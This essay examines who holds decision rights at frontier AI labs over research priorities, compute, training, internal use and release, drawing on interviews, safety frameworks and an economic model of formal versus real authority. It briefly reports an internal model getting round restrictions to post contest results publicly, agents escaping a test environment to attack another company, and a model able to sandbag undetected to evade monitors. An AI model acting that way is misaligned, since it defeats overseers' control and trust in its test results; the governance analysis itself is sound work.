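# Who decides at AI labs: human oversight of research priorities, scaling, pauses and releases

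## Who decides what in an AI lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Making such a model takes months of research and a great deal of compute, the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models. Somebody has to choose which ideas to try, how large a model to train, who may use it and when to stop. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that people still set the aims of its research, choose which findings deserve more work, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Scaling a system means putting more compute into training it, and deploying it means putting it to use.

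A few years ago the sentence would have been too obvious to print. OpenAI had reason to print it because agents, AI models that carry out many-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, now do about three days of work in its research organisation for each day that a person works. The company also had reason to reassure readers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that the post appeared days after the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk, and weeks after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The claim to examine is the company's one-sentence description of itself, and it leaves open which people decide and how.

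The sentence makes two separate claims. The first is about the judgement that many researchers exercise every day, and the second is about a handful of large decisions that a few senior people make. Two days later, Friar (2026) repeated only the first claim for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post about customers and revenue. A lab could let agents choose most of its experiments and still have a chief executive who weighs every release with care. The reverse is also possible, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

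The claim is also about the present. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company expects that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research, working alongside its own researchers. Using AI systems to develop better AI systems is usually called automated AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have written that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Their statement is a hope about how people and AI will divide the work, and it needs separate evidence.

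### From an idea to a release

A new model might begin as a researcher's idea, such as a new method of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for good results. A small test needs little compute. A larger one competes with every other project for the same chips, so somebody, usually a research lead, has to rank them. At OpenAI, Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, are the people who talk publicly about how they prioritise compute, as in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The ranking can exclude projects that would work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but does not prioritise this because automated research on alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) seems more urgent.

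Labs repeatedly decide which ideas get compute, and an idea that is given compute in March can lose it in May. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier lab into over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has adopted the scheme and describes the first category, "Decide", as covering what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources.

If the idea survives, the next decision is whether to start a large training run, one continuous process of training a model that can occupy a large share of a lab's compute. Research leaders usually make the case for a run, and the biggest runs tend to go to the chief executive because of their cost. Nobody knows the outcome when a run is approved. Pachocki wrote that large runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A lab can also hold back a large run while allowing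 smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reported that the company's largest planned run of one kind of training was on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

AI labs often use a model internally before releasing it. This internal deployment is easy to overlook because there is no launch and no customer, but the model may already be writing the code for its successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions approval for continued development and internal use separately from deployment. Typically, a group of safety specialists assesses the risk and a senior executive gives permission.

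The next decision is whether to release the model. Most of the published rules concern this decision and appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which labs set out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. In these documents, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab must apply stated safeguards or halt, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any residual risk, and the board may reverse the decision. The safety group has no veto, and leadership can decide without the group's recommendation.

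The decision to stop work can come at any stage. A research lead may drop a project for lack of results, an executive may halt training after an accident, and a board may hold back a finished product. OpenAI (2025) gave its board's safety committee as an example of a body that can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. A company can also set rules in advance for when to stop. Under the OpenAI framework, if a model crosses the highest threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A training run needs approval to start, but once started it continues unless someone decides to stop it.

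The power to make any one of these decisions is a decision right, and holding one does not imply holding another. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) make this point about research teams that mix people and AI systems in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*. They attach authority to particular actions, so one participant may propose, another approve, and a third redirect or stop. Job titles don't show this division, since a "critic" may find a serious flaw but have no power to halt the work.

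### Formal and real authority

A list of decision rights shows who may decide, but not whether they actually do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard treatment of this gap in economics, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

Suppose a manager's assistant brings her a proposal every morning, and she can refuse any of them. In a year she refuses none, because the assistant has read the files and she has not, and the proposals have generally turned out well. She still has all her formal authority, but her real authority may have passed to the assistant, who now determines what the office does by choosing what to propose.

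Aghion and Tirole put the same situation into a small model. A superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look identical until someone investigates. By making an effort the superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows picks her own best project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choices suit her. Her expected payoff is

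*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort to find out. The middle term is the one to watch. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* she knows nothing, he knows everything, and she signs. She does so willingly, since a blind choice of her own would probably be worse.

Suppose the superior investigates successfully one time in ten and the subordinate nine times in ten. His proposal then settles the matter in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of cases, although she could overrule him in every one. In the model, each extra unit of her checking, *E*, brings her (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *α* is 0.8, she gains 0.28*B* with this capable subordinate, against 0.76*B* with a poor one who learns the answer only three times in ten. The better the subordinate and the more closely their interests align, the less she gains by checking. So a superior can lose control without being lazy or deceived,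 because checking less is a sensible response to good help.

A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly checks their work less carefully or not at all. A researcher supervising several fast agents at once faces both problems.

The theory is about people, and not all of it carries over to machines. Much of the paper concerns motivation. Subordinates show more initiative when the boss interferes less, which can make some loss of control worth having, but there is no obvious reason why an AI model would work harder when left alone. The argument about information requires only that the proposer knows more than the approver and sometimes makes different choices than the approver would. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this argument to companies that take advice from AI systems, and argues that a system that proposes the options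 and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park's main worry is that these companies cannot change how the vendor trained the model. That worry applies less to a frontier lab, which can retrain its own model, but the lab still has the problem that the model influences which options its managers consider.

Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task, from 0, where nobody uses it, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the work and the human still makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI says, and they measure who does the work, so a task can move from 3 to 4 without any change to the rules about who must sign off.

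Approving a proposal unchanged does not always mean giving up control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a superior who could judge a minor matter deliberately leaves it alone and saves her interventions for important ones. A chief scientist who never overrules small experiments may still firmly control the large ones. They add that a superior who has not investigated a proposal can sometimes use her formal power to get information, by refusing to sign until the subordinate shows, with evidence she can check, that the proposal is not harmful. A rule that requires test results before a release works in much the same way, giving the approver some real authority even when she knows far less than the people or agents who did the work.

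### Three questions to ask of a decision

Anyone who makes such decisions, or judges them later, can apply the distinction by asking who had the right to make the decision, who could have changed it, and what record shows that they considered it.

The first question is the easiest, because the answer should exist in writing before the decision comes up. It should identify a person or a body with a defined membership. "The company decided" doesn't answer the question, and "leadership" answers it only partly. Where a policy lets the chief executive delegate, as OpenAI's does, one also has to know who the delegate was when the decision was made. The right to decide must also cover the specific action, since permission to train a model doesn't include permission to give it to staff.

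Whoever could have changed a decision had real authority over it, either through the power to reverse it or through influence over what reached the decider. A board may be able to overrule the chief executive, and an engineer may be able to halt a run, but that power is of little use if they hear of the decision a month later. If an agent ran forty experiments and reported the best three, it chose among the forty before any person was asked. Zheng and colleagues offer a usable test for approval. It is substantive only when the signer can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or pass it up. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial, and the signer may take the blame for an outcome she could not control. They add that explanations and confidence scores do not fix this on their own, since such information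 has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

The third question is about evidence. A signature is weak evidence because it proves only that the right person was there. A statement of reasons is better if it is specific enough for a later reader to find it wrong. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The conditions are the more useful part because anyone can later check whether they came about. A record of advice should not be treated as a record of the decision, since a file may contain a safety group's full reasoning and nothing about what the chief executive thought of it.

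Aghion and Tirole suggest counting refusals as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates who expect a refusal do not make the proposal. A year without a rejection might mean that the manager has stopped looking, or that her staff know exactly what she will accept. Written records are also weaker evidence now that AI agents can draft memos as readily as they write code, because the system that made a proposal may also have written the reasons for accepting it. Evidence of the decider's own work before the decision is harder to produce by default. It could be an objection she answered, a further test she asked for, or a condition she added to the draft.

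## Choosing research priorities and dividing computing power

Announcing a research priority has little effect unless a lab also gives projects the people and chips they need. According to research chiefs, leaders set a direction and teams propose projects that fit it. The people who divide the compute among those projects then review the results a few weeks or months later and decide which projects to continue. Most of this happens in meetings and spreadsheets that outsiders never see, so the best evidence is what the people in charge have said in interviews.

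### Who ranks the projects

Mark Chen has given the most detailed account. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that he and Pachocki review every project at OpenAI every one to two months. They work from a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, for a research organisation of about 500 people, and try to understand and rank each one. They convey the priorities to staff partly in words and partly through who gets compute. Chen said the hardest decisions are refusals, and that researchers try to arrange side deals for chips. He also said OpenAI spends more compute on exploratory research than on training the finished models, so the ranking affects a larger share of compute than news about giant training runs would suggest.

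If the two men spent half an hour on each of the 300 projects, one round would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and both have other work. For much of the list they presumably rely on what team leads tell them, and Aghion and Tirole would expect real authority over those projects to shift to the team leads.

By June 2026 OpenAI's leaders were concentrating on fewer decisions. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that allocation had become a little more "directive". Leaders give large blocks of compute to a few big bets, about three to five from each research organisation. Managers get flexible pools to use as they choose, and may also adjust the leaders' allocations. Chen named three broad areas of research, which were pre-training (which gives a model its general knowledge), RL, and alignment together with post-training (which shapes how a model behaves).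 If each area counts as one organisation, the leaders have between nine and fifteen bets to judge closely, which two people can manage. Chen said the long-term plan stays fairly stable, and each round of allocation is a chance to check whether people and chips are still on the most important work.

In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said he judges a method by whether researchers understand it, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it. OpenAI sets aside a large block of compute for the methods that scale best. He admitted that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, because the same compute could speed up many smaller projects a little. He accepts the inefficiency because a lab that grants all the small requests can fail to do the work that matters most.

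The most useful account of how Anthropic divides its computing power comes from Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer. In Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said that he spends 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute and that the company meets often to allocate it. Each team explains what it would do with the chips, and the group discusses the likely return. Model development competes for compute with serving customers and with employees' own use of the models. Rao said that the compute employees use could instead bring in billions of dollars of revenue. Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development and will not go below it even if customers get worse service. It can reallocate the rest at fairly short notice.

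Google DeepMind's leaders have said much less in public about how they rank projects. According to Google's staff profile *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, he leads both the development of the lab's generative models and their integration into Google's products, so he is responsible for aims that can compete for the same chips. At Meta, according to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, sets the scientific agenda, while Daniel Gross heads compute infrastructure. A project there would seem to need support from both. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart by Mann and Huang (2026), showed nearly 30 people reporting directly to Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in January 2026. With that many direct reports, he can't look closely at what each of them proposes. Neither source covers how often Meta ranks its projects or who settles disputes over chips.

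### Central choice, team budgets and reserved shares

Central ranking helps most when a project is too large or too unpopular for any one team to take on. Chen's example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When OpenAI began to push on them, staff asked why the company should bother when its existing methods worked so well. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, with the conviction to go on, and says that getting the company behind the idea still took a lot of steering. Teams with separate budgets might well have kept improving the existing methods. This project succeeded, but one success can't show how often similar projects fail.

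Team budgets leave the choice with people who know the work. A manager can back an odd idea without first persuading the chief scientist, and Chen said that parts of OpenAI's main research plan began as projects that nobody senior was steering. This fits the trade-off Aghion and Tirole described, in which a superior gives up some control and gets more initiative. The danger, as Pachocki described it, is that a lab makes slightly faster progress on everything and misses the large step. OpenAI's mix of a few central bets and flexible pools is a sensible compromise, but it complicates later audits. Managers can move compute after leaders have allocated it, so an auditor would need records of what each team used as well as the approved plan.

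A lab must also decide whether to guarantee safety research a share of computing power or make it compete with other work. Competition lets leaders move chips to whatever looks most valuable that month. A guaranteed share can go to weak projects when the safety team is short of good ideas, and it gives managers a reason to relabel other work as safety. But safety research often produces its benefits late, and often for people who are not customers, so it tends to do badly when leaders compare returns and is likely to do worst when chips are scarce.

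OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve compute for purposes other than safety, namely scalable methods and model development. Their leaders argue that without these reserves, long-term work would lose out to smaller or more urgent requests. That is also the best argument for reserving compute for safety, and it weakens the objection that a safety reserve would be inefficient.

### The 20 per cent promise

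In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team ten months later.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter at the time, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. The sources were anonymous, but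 Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise was. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent, and listed several possible readings. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The readings then give very different amounts:

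| Reading of the promise | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1% a year, the rest at the end | 1 | 17 | 20 | less than 1 |

A team that received 1 or 2 per cent a year would have had between 0.8 and 1.7 units by May 2024. That is a small fraction of what the 20-per-cent-a-year reading requires and less than half of what the 5 per cent reading does. On the back-loaded reading, however, OpenAI was on schedule and could have kept giving the team 1 per cent until July 2026 before anyone could prove a breach. The wording allows this reading, though hardly anyone who read the announcement in 2023 would have understood it that way.

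OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured "to date", but the announcement gave no figure for that amount. Labs buy more compute every year, so a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, 20 per cent of the first year's total would be under 7 per cent of the total in the second year, about 2 per cent in the third and less than 1 per cent in the fourth. It is unclear whether the reported 1 to 2 per cent refers to the 2023 base or to a later, larger total. If it refers to a total twice the size of the 2023 base, the team received 2 to 4 per cent of that base, still far below the promised 20.

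OpenAI has since said that it is upholding the commitment, and part of the dispute is now about whether the 20 per cent was for this team or for safety work across the company. The company announced the team and the compute together, which suggests the compute was for the team. A company-wide commitment would be even harder to check, because somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work.

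Kahn's sources also said the team lost its only effective advocate for compute when Sutskever left. He had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources said access to compute got worse after that episode, while another said it had been a problem from the start. On either account, the team had to argue for its chips every quarter, so its share was not reserved in practice. A promise of this kind can be checked only if it specifies an amount in chip-hours, a yearly schedule and the work that qualifies, and if someone outside the team's chain of command can see the usage records.

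### What labs promise safety research now

Anthropic publishes a detailed list of safety priorities, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and dates but no share of compute. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The goals cover security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy proposals for governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says that the company will openly grade its own progress. Many of the goals require departments to work together, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that the company hopes a public target will make them do it.

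On 2 April 2026 Anthropic recorded the first two goals it had met on its update page, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals had a target date of 1 April. Neither was very demanding, since a company can usually start a project or write a report if it wants to. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the original wording, target dates and outcomes, shows that the company had said beforehand that it was highly confident of finishing the report.

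The later entries are more informative because some record trade-offs. In May Anthropic moved one moonshot deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for a broad set of more basic security improvements. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of that project, a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. It met another goal nearly three months early with an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and did in a day or two what had taken outside participants weeks or months.

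In the same October update, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which had included, among other things, a systematic check of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic tried the check on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews were missing, and stopped running it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. The company says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most useful. For now, the alignment part of the Roadmap contains only a minimum plan to keep the published Constitution up to date, while the policy part has gained two goals with dates.

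An outsider can learn much more from this log than from the 2023 promise, because it records what Anthropic planned to do and by when, and why it changed its plans. The log does not show how much the company spends. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the Roadmap but objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals. October's changes strengthen the case for this, since a minimum budget for alignment would have stayed in place when Anthropic dropped the goal. Without one, the public can't tell whether alignment work grew or shrank afterwards.

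The blogger thezvi was harsher about the new policy as a whole, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it leaves Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. As a list of research priorities, though, the Roadmap has some value even without legal or contractual force, because employees can hold colleagues to its published dates and critics can see if the company drops a goal.

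### OpenAI's changing goal for automated research

OpenAI's best-known research priority is building an AI that does research. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. He added that the company might "totally fail". In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) describes the 2028 goal as an AI that handles research projects from start to finish. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes Pachocki describing a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The goal was still the company's "North Star" in March 2026, according to a summary of Heaven's (2026) *OpenAI is throwing everything into building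 a fully automated researcher*.

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki softened the 2028 goal to having AI do a significant fraction of research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder described this as backing away from full automation and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The retreat may be smaller than it looks, because in the same post OpenAI put building an automated AI researcher first among its three main goals. It added that the system should remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people".

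The measure of success did change. The October goal concerned what a system could do on its own, while the June goal concerns how much of the work AI does. A lab could meet the June goal with agents that never choose a research question. OpenAI also put no number on "significant fraction", so it can decide in 2028 what counts.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Because the definition included human direction, meeting the goal does not show whether the system could choose research questions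 well.

Pursuing automated research also makes it harder to separate safety spending from other spending. Pachocki told The Transcript Desk that the pace of OpenAI's research was coming to depend on the quality of its current models, and that he wanted to use better models to speed up alignment work in particular. OpenAI similarly wrote in June that researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. This may well be true, but if a better automated researcher helps with alignment, almost any improvement to it can count as an investment in safety, and a promise to reserve a share for safety would mean very little.

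### Should people choose the questions?

OpenAI's leaders say that deciding what is worth doing should remain a human job, but they have defended that view only briefly. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, defend it more fully in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so their argument doesn't depend on flaws that the next model might fix.

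Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two conditions for handing a research task to AI. The first, human understanding, allows people to delegate a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without the AI, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. An outsider can't observe whether a researcher chose a question or merely accepted the one an AI ranked first, so they ask for a named person who is accountable for each question, can give reasons for pursuing it, and has real authority to reject the AI's proposal.

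Suppose an agent at a lab proposes forty changes to an RL method and recommends one. A researcher can accept the recommendation and still pass the test if she set the standard in advance, can explain the choice, and could have refused it. The standard might be, for example, that the gain must persist when the training run is ten times larger. Under the test, people can delegate many routine choices this way. Deciding whether the next block of chips goes to that RL method or to alignment research is a different kind of choice, because it depends on what the lab is trying to achieve.

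An analogy from Heidari and Mohseni suggests why a research chief should still make that decision even if an AI understood human values perfectly. If a computer could predict the winner of an election with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Heidari and Mohseni also worry about everyone consulting the same adviser, since AI assistance tends to make ideas more alike. That could be a particular problem in a lab where one model helps teams write their proposals and helps leaders rank them.

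The strongest objection is that if AI would choose better projects, people who insist on choosing will delay some discoveries, and in medicine people will die because of the delay. Heidari and Mohseni answer that society can use a treatment that works before anyone understands it, as it did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. That helps defend their condition on understanding, but much less their condition on direction, because patients can't receive a treatment that nobody chose to look for. They also say that people need not turn down better proposals, only judge them by standards that people have set. This limits the loss to the time spent on review and the good ideas that reviewers wrongly reject. They concede that some loss remains, and that extreme urgency can justify putting speed before understanding. A frontier lab can nearly always claim urgency, and Pachocki has said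 that he feels "a great sense of urgency" about his own projects.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a rival rule, which is to assign tasks to people and AI systems according to demonstrated competence, available information, risk and accountability, without assuming in advance what either should do. Under this rule, people should choose the questions for now because they are comparatively good at it, though experiments on AI research judgement could change that. The rule seems right for picking experiments, since a lab can check afterwards which picks worked. It gives less guidance on choosing between aims. A lab can show that an AI is better at raising a test score, but nobody can measure whether it is better at deciding how much the score matters until people have agreed on what they want.

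The argument for human direction is also awkward for the labs that might cite it. Heidari and Mohseni want public institutions and the communities affected by research to set its goals, and researchers to decide on methods and interpretation. Two executives ranking projects in a spreadsheet are human and accountable to their employer, but they are not a public deliberating about its future. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that science already falls short of this ideal and that AI companies are not bound by scientific norms as universities are.

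Safety frameworks do little to involve anyone else in the choice. Anthropic gives the unredacted Roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, so they can at least see the priorities and object to them. According to Anthropic's update page, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund report that the board and the trust must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause. All these powers concern the risks of models that Anthropic has built or is building, and none lets the trust move chips from one research programme to another.

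A framework can still change priorities indirectly, by making a safeguard a condition of release. Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, because it had to meet the policy's standard. A team working on such a filter has a strong claim on compute, since the company can't release the product without the filter. But management writes these conditions and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fourth revision in under five months. In the February rewrite, Anthropic committed to pursue the Roadmap goals relevant to the capability threshold on automated research, and it sets those goals itself.

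## Deciding to train further and to use a model inside the company

A model that researchers use as a coding agent can shape its successor well before its own release. Its mistakes can end up in the successor's code, and if it speeds up the work, the successor arrives sooner. A review held only at release might come after months of such work. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during the development of models at its highest capability level, "irrespective of deployment plans".

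An internal model can also directly affect people outside the company, even when nobody there has decided to publish anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to staff for limited, monitored use. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to report its results only on the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly, getting round the restrictions that should have stopped it. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in a string of record-setting entries.

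### From a forecast to a decision

Labs test a model during training by saving a copy of it, called a checkpoint. At OpenAI, if forecasts and an analysis of possible harms suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before its release, the company selects a checkpoint and applies its safety framework to it. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leaders. The group may find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive tests, some of them run by outsiders. Training then continues as before, continues with more safeguards, or stops.

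Whoever makes the forecast has considerable authority, because if a research team expects only a modest gain, the Safety Advisory Group may have no early checkpoint to review. OpenAI partly guards against this by starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But this also depends on someone expecting a large gain, and Pachocki has said large runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

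Anthropic's original policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a model that passed its tests below the danger level even if training then grew up to six times larger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that existing methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. After finishing one round of tests three days late, the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved the tests, but it also allows more training between them.

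A model might be able to do more than a test shows if it had better tools or prompts. OpenAI tries to get close to the model's maximum ability by testing at the highest settings with a version that rarely refuses, but it still treats the result as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This doesn't show that Astra usually sandbags, but it makes a low score less reassuring. When sandbagging is a concern, OpenAI's framework calls for either a test method that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

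The final judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a lab has to decide what to do when it is unsure. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. A lab can also pause development when no threshold requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

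### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have at least one threshold for automated AI research. The Google DeepMind entries below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
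| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or bring about a new generation of models in one fifth of the usual time, for several months | OpenAI's progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost | The human team |

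When a model reaches High in this category, OpenAI requires only strong security controls, chiefly to protect the model from theft, but at Critical it requires a halt to development. OpenAI calls the speed test for Critical a lagging indicator, and the lag could be long. Its example of a generation is the step between its earlier reasoning models o1 and o3, and at one fifth of the 2024 time that step would take four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built three new generations before it met the test for stopping. The other test for Critical, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could give an earlier warning if somebody can recognise such an agent.

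An invented lab shows how far apart the thresholds are. Suppose that it made progress at the same rate in 2024 as on average from 2018 to 2024, and that a new generation took 20 weeks, as OpenAI's example implies. Suppose also that its rate of progress depends equally on research labour, *L*, and compute, *C*:

progress = *k* × √(*L* × *C*),

where *k* is a constant. The square root means that doubling labour alone does not double progress, because researchers still have to wait for chips. Now hold compute fixed and let AI agents add to the labour. An assistant for every researcher, if each adds as much as another researcher would, doubles *L*.

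| Research labour | Overall progress | Time per generation | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times 2024 | 1.4 times | 14 weeks | OpenAI's High |
| 9 times 2024 | 3 times | 7 weeks | OpenAI's High, Anthropic's |
| 25 times 2024 | 5 times | 4 weeks | OpenAI's High and Critical, Anthropic's |

In the middle row, the lab has crossed Anthropic's threshold but is still well short of OpenAI's Critical speed test. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold doesn't include a number, so its reviewers could reasonably decide either way in the first row, but in the second they would find it hard to deny that the lab had crossed it.

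The first row also shows why Anthropic had to clarify its wording. Readers of the February 2026 policy could take "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" to mean either that AI had doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it had always meant overall progress. In the first row, the invented lab would cross the threshold on the productivity reading, but on Anthropic's reading its researchers would have to become four times as productive to cross it. Under the clarified policy, a large gain in researchers' output is not enough by itself.

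Overall progress is the better measure of whether AI is improving faster than anyone can oversee it, which is what people worry about. But it is harder to attribute to AI, because labs also buy more chips every year, and those would speed up research even without agents. The choice of baseline matters too. If progress in 2024 ran at twice the 2018 to 2024 average, a lab that kept up its 2024 pace would match Anthropic's figure with no help from AI. OpenAI's Critical speed would be ten times that average. An assessor therefore has to estimate how fast the lab would have moved without its agents, which nobody can observe directly.

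Anthropic's earlier threshold was more concrete. In March 2025 the company split its AI research threshold in two, and the lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross this level, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A failed test can show that a model isn't ready for a job, but once the model passes the tests, somebody must judge whether it could do everything else a junior colleague does, such as noticing that an assignment makes no sense.

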